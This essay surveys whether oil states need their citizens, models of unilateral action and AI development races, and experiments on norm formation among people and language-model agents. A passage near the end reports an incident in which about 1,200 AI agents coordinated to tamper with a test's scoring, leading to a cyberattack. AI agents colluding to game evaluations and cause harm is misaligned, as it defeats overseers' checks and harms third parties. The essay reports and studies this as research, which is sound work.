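The Gulf monarchies are hard to interpret. They had no class of large landowners and only minimal states before the middle of the twentieth century, so they might have stayed autocratic without oil. But several of them also have very high oil incomes per citizen, which is where the rentier mechanism should be strongest. Discounting them would give less weight to the governments that depend least on their people.

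Oil has probably helped some autocracies to last since the 1970s. Researchers agree less about whether it harms existing democracies, which matters more for people who have political rights now and could lose them. Lall's results suggest that oil has made democracies less stable since 1980, but Ross reports some studies that find it stabilises them and others that find no effect.

### Norway and Oman

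Norway has a great deal of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. Its government invests the oil money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), a paper on wages and automation, cites Norway as a counterexample to the usual link between mineral wealth and poor government.

The usual explanation is that Norway had good institutions before it discovered oil. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a press that watched them. Shared norms probably mattered too. A parliamentary majority could vote to spend the fund on its own supporters, but its members would expect other parties, journalists and many of their own voters to condemn them. A country that writes the same rules after finding oil may not have those expectations to back them up.

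Economic models that Ross reviews support this explanation. In them, a windfall makes a country richer if its institutions already reward production, and poorer if they reward taking wealth from others. But windfalls can also damage institutions. In Brazil, a 10 per cent rise in federal payments to local governments was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found. Smith and Waldner describe a study that linked oil and coal income in American states to lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. Strong national institutions may therefore limit the harm without preventing it entirely.

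Norway is only one country, though, and it differs from most oil states in many ways, such as having a small population and having already been fairly prosperous. A reader of Drago and Laine's essays raised this objection to their comparison of Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, arguing that the usual story doesn't come close to proving that good institutions made the difference. They cited the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl in reply. She argued that states dependent on the same export come to resemble one another unless they did a lot of state-building beforehand. Her theory fits Norway, but so would other theories. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, provides better evidence. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

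Norway also never stopped needing its people. If oil supplies 30 per cent of the government's revenue, the government must still raise the other 70 per cent elsewhere, and Norwegians still have to teach, nurse and repair the roads. Norway's success shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but that is easier than preserving the political influence of people whose work nobody needs.

Oman has never been a democracy, but its people also benefited from oil. Between 1995 and 2014 it had about the same resource income per head as Equatorial Guinea, roughly $8,000 a year. Each country had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

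Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the fear Oman's rulers had of an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them. The rulers used public services to win people away from it. Across many countries, Eibl and Hertog found that oil states facing such a threat improved health and education more over the next 15 years than oil states without one. Secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher. Separatist movements had no such effect, perhaps because better public services don't satisfy people who want their own country.

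So people can have leverage over a ruler who doesn't need their work or taxes, as Orwell thought they could if they had weapons. Omanis gained clinics and schools through this leverage, but not control of the government. People could also lose it more easily if machines did the work of soldiers and police. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolts much less of a threat, and they point out that a ruler who grants benefits out of fear can take them back once the fear passes.

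### Where AI differs from oil

The comparison with oil understates the risk from AI in one respect. Oil can't do anyone's job, so people in an oil state can still earn a living in other ways, and their government may want them to do so before the oil runs out. Saudi Arabia, for example, has been trying to develop other industries. AI might compete with people in almost every industry at once, and there is no reason to expect it to run out.

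The comparison may be too pessimistic in another respect, because AI could make ordinary people richer even as they do a smaller share of the work. *Resolving the automation paradox* models a competitive economy in which wages can rise while workers' share of income falls. It suggests that democracy is in danger when workers also own little of the capital. If most people held shares in AI companies, they would have an income that an official couldn't stop by changing the rules for a benefit. A government could tax that income, so it would have taxpayers again. But dividends don't depend on the shareholder's education, so the government would gain little by educating people. Small shareholders also can't go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could live comfortably on such income while losing their say over what the economy produces.

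Many governments may not get an oil-like windfall from AI. Governments could nationalise oil fields in the 1970s because the fields could not be moved, but companies can move AI profits abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where a foreign company supplies the AI, charges local firms a licence fee and records its profit abroad. In the model, a tax on robots works because the robots are in the country, but it misses the larger profits from AI. Taxing those profits requires a levy on AI revenue or on the licence fee as it leaves the country. Without such a levy, a country in this position could lose income tax as people lost their jobs, get nothing in return, and still depend on its remaining taxpayers.

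Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax" to deal with this. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. With a 10 per cent tax, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it charges. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would also get some of the money. The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging firms from investing in AI.

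A tax on tokens has several practical problems. Companies could under-report tokens, and a business could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers. AI companies might move to countries that tax them less. The United States has already threatened tariffs against European countries that tax digital services, and it could do the same to countries that tax tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries could resist such pressure better than one country alone.

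They also say governments should adopt the tax while they still have a reason to care about citizens, and cite oil states as a warning. Their claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is hard to reconcile with Eibl and Hertog's account of Oman, though the worry about incentives doesn't depend on it. A government funded by token taxes would need people as customers even if it didn't need them as workers, which might give it some reason to keep them prosperous. But if most of those customers lived on government payments, the tax on their purchases would largely return the government's own money.

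## Formal models of many developers: acting alone and racing

The history of armies and oil states is mostly about whether rulers need people. It helps less in deciding how many groups should be able to build or release something dangerous, so researchers have mostly studied that question with mathematical models. Two of the best-known models cover the main reasons for limiting a capability to a few groups, which are that any one group might act alone and that competitors cut corners on safety. Both models also allow for differences in how the groups behave towards one another, which may matter as much as how many there are.

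### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, a harmful act can go ahead because one person fails to see the harm, even if they all mean well and most of them do see it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England in 1859 so that he could hunt them. Many other people could have introduced rabbits to Australia but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so tends to pay too much.

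Suppose each of n people independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a good one. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10 per cent, the act happens 41 per cent of the time with five people and 88 per cent with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the errors people make. Each person's estimate of the act's value is the true value plus a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the act worthwhile. With four people, the chance that someone goes ahead is about 50 per cent. Nobody needs to be selfish or biased for this to happen, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. As the group grows, that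 estimate tends to get further from the true value, even though the average estimate tends to get closer.

A norm of acting only when most of the group agrees removes most of the problem. With five people and p at 10 per cent, at least three have to be wrong at once, which has a 0.9 per cent chance of happening. With twenty people, the chance is less than one in a million. Adding people therefore makes harm less likely under this norm, even though it makes harm more likely when everyone follows their own judgement.

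The norm works only if almost everyone follows it, though. If one of the five ignores the majority, the chance of harm rises from 0.9 per cent back to about 10 per cent, because that person's mistake alone is enough to cause harm. If two ignore it, the chance is 19 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block something good. If a treaty needs five governments to ratify it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the treaty fails 41 per cent of the time. Under a majority rule, it would fail only 0.9 per cent of the time. Giving all five a veto does protect very well against harmful acts, which go ahead only if all five are wrong. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions, though some vetoes reflect national interests and not honest mistakes.

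These figures change if people tend to make the same mistakes. If all five relied on one report, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of harm would be 10 per cent whether one person could act or three had to agree. If they relied on the same report half the time and judged independently otherwise, harm would happen about 25 per cent of the time when anyone could act and 5 per cent of the time under majority rule. So shared errors make acting alone less dangerous than the simple formula implies, but they make voting less useful. AI developers who run the same safety tests and hire from the same few universities probably share many errors.

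Voting can even make things worse if each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of five people has a 60 per cent chance of mistaking the harmful act for a good one, the majority gets it wrong 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if one of them decides for everybody.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people in this situation, which says that anyone acting for the common good should reduce their willingness to act alone, or to block others alone, enough to cancel the curse. The paper suggests several ways to do this.

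The most obvious solution is for people to share what they know and talk it over. But they may not know who else could act, and sometimes they disagree about whether to share the information at all, as when scientists discover how to make a virus more contagious.

People can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Each person's decision to act matters only if everyone else has decided not to, so each should ask what the act is probably worth given that all the others decided against it. In one example, possible acts are good or bad equally often, and both their values and people's errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, that person should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only when their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only when it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt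 that real people can do this calculation reliably.

Finally, people can keep their own opinion and let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, since tall people are no more optimistic than short ones. A majority vote is better because it also reduces the effect of individual mistakes. People who can't hold a vote can try to imagine its result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines the following February.

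The most common objection is that the world owes a lot to people who ignored their peers. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) call it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their admission that history may not support them. Bostrom and his coauthors answer the objection by saying that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that scholars used to be much too deferential, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

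The second reply suggests that people may still be too deferential. A blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires, so deliberately conforming more would be too much. Bostrom and colleagues think this is less likely in modern science, which gives prizes for originality and for being first. The same is probably true of AI companies.

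A harder problem is deciding who gets a vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most of the other people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. The American public might have voted in favour, but nobody could have asked them without revealing what was in the papers. A vote among those able to act can also be biased towards acting, because people who thought a technology too dangerous may never have learned to build it. If the heads of AI companies voted on whether to build a risky system, the vote would exclude everyone who had stayed out of the industry because they feared such systems.

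The principle could also help people with harmful aims. The 2013 paper gives the example of a crime cartel that any one boss can wreck by leaving. People outside the cartel are better off if the bosses don't defer to one another. Similarly, when an official alone blocks an unlawful plan by refusing to join it, the principle would seem to require that official to go along if most colleagues approve. A norm of conformity could therefore discourage such refusals, which are one of the main checks on a leader who wants to seize power.

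I would not throw out the principle because of these objections, but they narrow it.

The argument for deferring to a group is most convincing when nobody can undo the act, as with publishing a model's weights, and when the group does not stand to gain from the harm.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that agree about the facts but each want to win, whereas people in the curse model share a goal but disagree about the facts. In the race, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Differences in capability mostly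 decide the race when μ is large, and differences in safety level mostly decide it when μ is small.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its level by a tiny amount, ε.

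- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(ne). Since s can't be more than 1, they take full precautions whenever μ is at least ne. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. The number of teams matters because a team in a crowded race rarely wins, so it has little to lose by making its own AI less safe.

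With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If enmity (e) falls to 0.2, the risk is zero for both. At that level, adding teams raises the risk only in larger groups, and it reaches 50 per cent with ten teams.

Enmity is a motive rather than a norm, although a norm of sharing the benefits of AI could reduce it. A norm of taking full precautions would help more directly, but it would be hard to keep because each team could gain by breaking it. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both take full precautions, compared with 0.25 when they race. But if one team keeps to full safety, the other can raise its own payoff to about 0.54 by lowering its safety to 0.82, which leaves the safer team with only 0.33.

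Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

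A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team is safe only if it has a comfortable lead, because a close rival forces it to hurry. So in this model, low enmity makes the race perfectly safe only when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought such ignorance was fairly realistic in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It is less realistic now that companies can test one another's products.

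More teams can lower the risk, but only when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The risk was already small, so this is a weak argument for having more developers.

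Basu and Weibull (2024), in *A knowledge curse*, show that information can be harmful even without a race. In their example, two people each choose between actions A and B, and the payoffs depend on the phase of the moon. If they don't know that the moon matters, both choose A and get 53 on average, because A gives them 4 each in one phase and 102 each in the other. A scientist then discovers the pattern. In the phase where both could get 102, each person can now gain 1 by switching to B, whatever the other does, but when both switch they get only 2 each. Their average falls from 53 to 3. Neither person can do better by staying ignorant, because an informed person always does slightly better than an uninformed one. Basu and Weibull point out that the harm disappears if people care enough about the common good. Here, two people who used the discovery to choose whatever was best for both would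 average 100.

### What newer race models add

Several economists returned to these questions in 2026, and most agree that more competitors make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed amount of resources divided among firms, which can spend them on speed or safety. With more firms, more of the total goes to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm anyway, so it may as well try to win.

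Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the risk of catastrophe in a similar race. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. The risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between the figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

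Gan's baseline assumes that an extra company adds no risk if everyone's speed stays the same, so the whole increase in risk comes from competition. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of risk, companies may slow down as more join, because the prize is a smaller part of what they stand to lose. Total risk still rises with each added company, up to five, the most Gan tested.

A common rule makes a much larger difference than the number of companies. If three companies all followed the pace that was best for them jointly, the risk would fall from 75 to 6 per cent. If only one did, the risk would fall only to 57 per cent, because the other two would slow down only partly. In a version that starts from a risk of 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one firm acting first, and find that rivals slow down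 in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is large enough, and the prize has to be larger when there are more companies.

Gan also finds that companies would stop racing if they all published every discovery about capabilities immediately, because none of them could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information can make a race more dangerous, because a weak team that knows how strong its rivals are knows it needs to take risks. In Gan's model, companies share the discoveries themselves, so no company is weak. But the catastrophe in this model is an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend, and the model leaves out what outsiders might do with the published discoveries. Publishing everything could slow the race while giving many more people the means to cause harm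 alone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reverses the older result about information more directly. In its model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety improves at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once and can't react to one another, so they can use information only to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. Firms that can watch and respond to each other can also use it to hold back on the condition that the other does. That seems closer to how AI companies compete, since they release new models every few months, so there is more reason to trust the newer result.

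Whether Fudenberg and Koh's firms race also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the danger is low, they always race. When it is high, they can't keep racing forever, because each would rather pause than risk losing all its future profits. In between, either racing or restraint can last, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. Expectations of the kind that support a norm can therefore decide the outcome. Even a risk low enough for the firms to keep racing could be unacceptable to everyone else, because the firms count only their own lost profits.

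*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two rival countries, also finds that self-interest can lead to a halt. A country that loses the race safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W plays the same role as enmity in the older model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can even make firms too slow, if each waits to learn from a rival's experiments, and that firms with similar technology are more likely to rush. Similarity may therefore reduce the unilateralist's curse, by making people's mistakes overlap, but also make racing worse.

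### What the models leave out

None of these models includes the danger that the winner will use AI to dominate everybody else. In the 2013 race model, disaster is the only bad outcome for the world, so a team that wins safely counts as a success whatever it does next. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which follows from their assumptions. But a merger also removes a rival that might have stopped the winner from dominating everybody else. The models are evidence about accidents and bad judgement, but they can't show whether having fewer developers is better overall.

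Bostrom and colleagues also leave out people who want to do harm. Their formula doesn't account for the offence-defence balance, since it includes no way to repair the damage once someone has acted.

Models often fix the number of competitors too. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players, though it acknowledges that the real race may have more. Such models can show when rivals hold back, but not what adding a third or fourth competitor would change.

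Little real-world data exists to test these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also states that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors. It finds only limited evidence on whether companies' voluntary safety measures work in the long run. The direction of the racing effect is therefore plausible, but nobody knows its size.

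Finally, the models take norms and expectations as given. Bostrom and colleagues work out what happens if everyone follows a rule, and Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint can last once both firms expect it. Neither model explains how a group without such a rule or expectation would come to share one.

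## Experiments on how norms form and change in groups

Experimenters can study how a group comes to share a rule, which the race models take as given. They put people or AI agents into a group with no leader, see whether the members settle on one way of acting, and then test how many dissenters are needed to change that behavior.

### How many dissenters can change a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was, yet every group soon settled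 on one name.

The researchers then added people who worked for them and always used a different name. In five of the groups, these dissenters made up less than 25 per cent, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the other members had adopted the new name. In the other five groups, the dissenters made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most of the other members adopted it. The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group. In one pair of groups, a single extra dissenter made the difference between failure and success.

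Such a small minority can win because people judge what is normal from the few partners they remember. Participants behaved roughly as if they chose the name that most of their last 12 partners had used. If 15 per cent of a group uses the new name, the chance that most of someone's last 12 partners used it is about 0.07 per cent. If 25 per cent use it, the chance is 1.4 per cent, about twenty times as high. Anyone who switches then exposes later partners to the new name, so past a certain point people switch to it faster than they switch back.

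Centola and colleagues don't expect the threshold to be 25 per cent everywhere. In their model, people with shorter memories are easier to tip, and people attached to the old convention are only slightly harder to tip.

In that experiment, nobody had a reason to prefer one name to another. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, gave people a reason to change the norm but made those who changed first lose money. They divided 1,020 people into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, people were paired at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more for choosing blue, so blue became the norm. The payments then changed for one person after another, until everyone would have earned more from green. But partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, and a person's penalty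 was larger when more of the group chose the other colour.

The tipping point depends on the extra payment for green, b, and the largest possible penalty, p. Suppose a share q of the group has switched to green, and the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour.

- Someone who chooses green meets a partner who chose blue with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q). The average cost is p(1 − q)².
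- Someone who chooses blue pays pq² on average, by the same reasoning.
- Green is worth choosing once b is at least the difference between the two, which is p(1 − 2q). This happens when q reaches 0.5 − 0.5b/p.

The tipping point is 30 per cent of the group if b is 40 per cent of p, and 43 per cent if b is 14 per cent of p. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would abandon blue if the tipping point was below about 35 per cent, because enough people would be willing to go first. They expected the other groups to stay with blue. Their predictions were correct for 96 per cent of the groups. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and kept a norm that had become bad for them. Groups were more likely to change when their members had a common understanding of the benefits of changing.

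So penalties can protect a norm from dissenters, but they protect harmful norms too.

### Conventions among AI agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar experiment with language models. Each group usually had 24 agents, all copies of the same model, and played a "naming game":

1. A program picks two agents at random. It gives each one the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of that agent's last five turns.
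2. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ.
4. The program adds the result to both agents' records and picks another pair.

The instructions don't mention a group, and agents are rewarded only for agreeing with their partner. Even so, groups using three of the four models agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds, while those using the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

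The groups also had preferences that the individual agents lacked. When the only letters were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no record of earlier turns chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one match, agents almost always repeated their letter, and after one mismatch they almost always switched. A bias towards M appeared after two mismatches in a row. Agents then chose M 85 per cent of the time if their latest partner had chosen M, but in an otherwise identical situation where the partner had chosen Q, they chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. By their third turn, agents favoured M overall, so later partners met M more often and copied it. All 40 groups settled on M.

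Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that never changed their letter, to find out how many it took to overturn an agreement.

| Model | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 | Share of dissenters needed to overturn M | Share needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 | 40 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 42% | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 21% | 21% |

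Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without any dissenters. These figures are approximate, because each comes from ten or fewer runs and one agent is 4 per cent of a group of 24. But the models differ far too much to assume that the human figure of about 25 per cent applies to AI agents.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggest that the models may just be repeating what they learned from research papers. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues, in a published *Reply* (2025), point out that strictly following this advice would prevent a group from agreeing, because different pairs would stick with different letters. Research papers also can't explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandon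 Q for M. The reply is persuasive about which letter wins. The criticism matters most to anyone who wants to use AI agents as substitutes for people in experiments. The agents that companies deploy were trained on the same papers, so their habits matter wherever they came from.

The number of dissenters also matters less when some agents have many more contacts than others, because a norm can then depend on a small share of agents. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents using an earlier study's record of how four models choose in every possible situation. In a network of 10,000 where a few agents had many connections, the median share of dissenters needed to overturn a convention was 16 per cent if they were in random positions, 3 per cent if they held the best-connected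 positions and 35 per cent if they held the least-connected ones.

Conformity can also keep a group in a position that its members would not otherwise choose. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) told one agent at a time what the others in a group of 50 thought about an issue, then asked for its opinion. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion in a pair was close to ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]. Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, h measures its own leaning, and m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first.

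For example, if β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 6 per cent of the time when nine-tenths of the group holds the second. A large group that starts with the second opinion will therefore tend to keep it. If h is 0.3, the agents' own leaning is strong enough to bring the group back to the first opinion. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60 per cent of the issues. On one issue, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they left.

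Agents can also coordinate to do things their developers don't want. Passaro and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Most of these experiments used groups of identical agents, so it is misleading to treat each agent as an independent actor. The different quirks of 24 people might partly cancel out, but 24 copies of Llama 3.1 differ only in what they remember and all favour M in the same situations. A developer who retrains the model can change every copy at once, without first winning over a quarter of them. If developers train a model to refuse to help anyone seize power, that norm will probably hold or fail in many copies together.

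### Sharing a fishery

Anyone who keeps to the name that everyone else uses gives up nothing, and anyone who breaks the convention alone loses money. Restraint in AI development is different, because a company that skips safety tests while its rivals carry them out may gain customers. Experiments in which agents share a limited resource are closer to this situation.

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of a model catch fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each copy takes 10 tons, 50 are left and the lake refills. If one takes 15 instead, it gains 5 tons, but the lake recovers only to 90, and all five share the loss. If everyone takes 12 tons a month, the fish run out in the third month. Two other versions of the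 task replace the fish with pasture or clean river water.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models and counted how often the resource lasted for 12 months. It did so in 53 per cent of runs with GPT-4o, the best model, 47 per cent with Claude 3 Opus and 40 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo. Most models failed in every run, often in the first month. Among the four most successful models, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they couldn't talk to each other.

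The researchers also tried telling agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, less of the resource would be left the next month. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning, which asks "What if everybody does that?", universalization. With the warning, the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the warning also gave the agents the safe limit, which many of them couldn't work out for themselves, so the improvement may have come as much from knowing the limit as from moral reasoning.

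A greedy newcomer did more damage than a similar share of dissenters did in the human naming experiment. When four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a selfish fifth agent joined, the survival rate was 33 per cent instead of 53. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. This is weak evidence, since each condition had only 15 runs and the difference is three runs. But it fits the incentives, because a greedy agent gains by breaking the norm even if no other agent does.

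Later models have done better, though the rules differ too much for exact comparisons. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 agents kept a shared resource going for nearly the full 50-round limit. Groups of the larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among them, lasted longer when their instructions made them altruistic, but altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes took too little and starved.

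Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, none of them among the most capable available by then. Each group had five agents, and each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. With a plentiful lake, 72.5 per cent of groups kept the fishery going to the end with at least one survivor, and 52.5 per cent did so without anyone starving. When agents could also write and vote on laws, these figures rose to 85 and 75 per cent. A program enforced the laws, which set catch limits and penalties, for example. The improvement is promising but uncertain, because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

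Laws helped much less when the lake could feed only four of the five agents. No group avoided starvation without laws, and 2.5 per cent did with them. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but these proposals passed only 1.6 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent who would leave. Rehm also put two versions of one expulsion law to a vote. The version whose preview named the agent to be expelled passed 8 per cent of the time. The version that delayed the expulsion, and whose preview named nobody, passed 55 per cent of the time.

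A shared reserve of 100 units raised the share of groups that avoided starvation to 27.5 per cent, and nearly all of these groups kept all five members. Letting one agent make the laws alone raised the share only to 15 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Groups may therefore find it easier to agree on costly rules if they can compensate whoever would lose the most.

### What sustains costly norms outside the laboratory

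The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how real communities manage shared resources. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) covers mountain meadows in Switzerland and Japan, water projects in the Philippines and California, and fisheries in Canada and Turkey. Some communities' arrangements had lasted a long time, while others were fragile or had failed. The successful communities didn't share any particular set of rules, so Ostrom looked for more general conditions and identified eight.

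One of them is monitoring by the users themselves or by people who answer to them. Field research has found that people often follow rules they made themselves, even when the rules require sacrifice, as long as they believe most others are following them too. Monitoring gives them a reason to believe this. In Piatti and colleagues' fishery, monitoring was automatic because everyone saw every catch.

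Another is graduated penalties, which depend on the seriousness of the offence and the circumstances. A herder who grazes one cow too many during a drought might get a warning, while someone who does it every summer pays a heavy fine. A mild first penalty lets people correct a mistake without driving them out of the group. Piatti and colleagues' agents had no formal penalties, and making excuses and punishing others together made up only 1 per cent of what they said. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar fishery and adds a way for agents to report one another.

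Ostrom also found that most of the people affected by the rules could help change them. They knew local conditions and could fix a rule that had stopped working, which may help a group avoid the trap in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment. Clear boundaries mattered too, because people have little reason to leave fish in the lake if strangers can take them.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) compared Ostrom's conditions with 91 later studies and found good support for them. But the evidence is observational, so it can't rule out that communities whose members already trust one another find both monitoring and cooperation easier.

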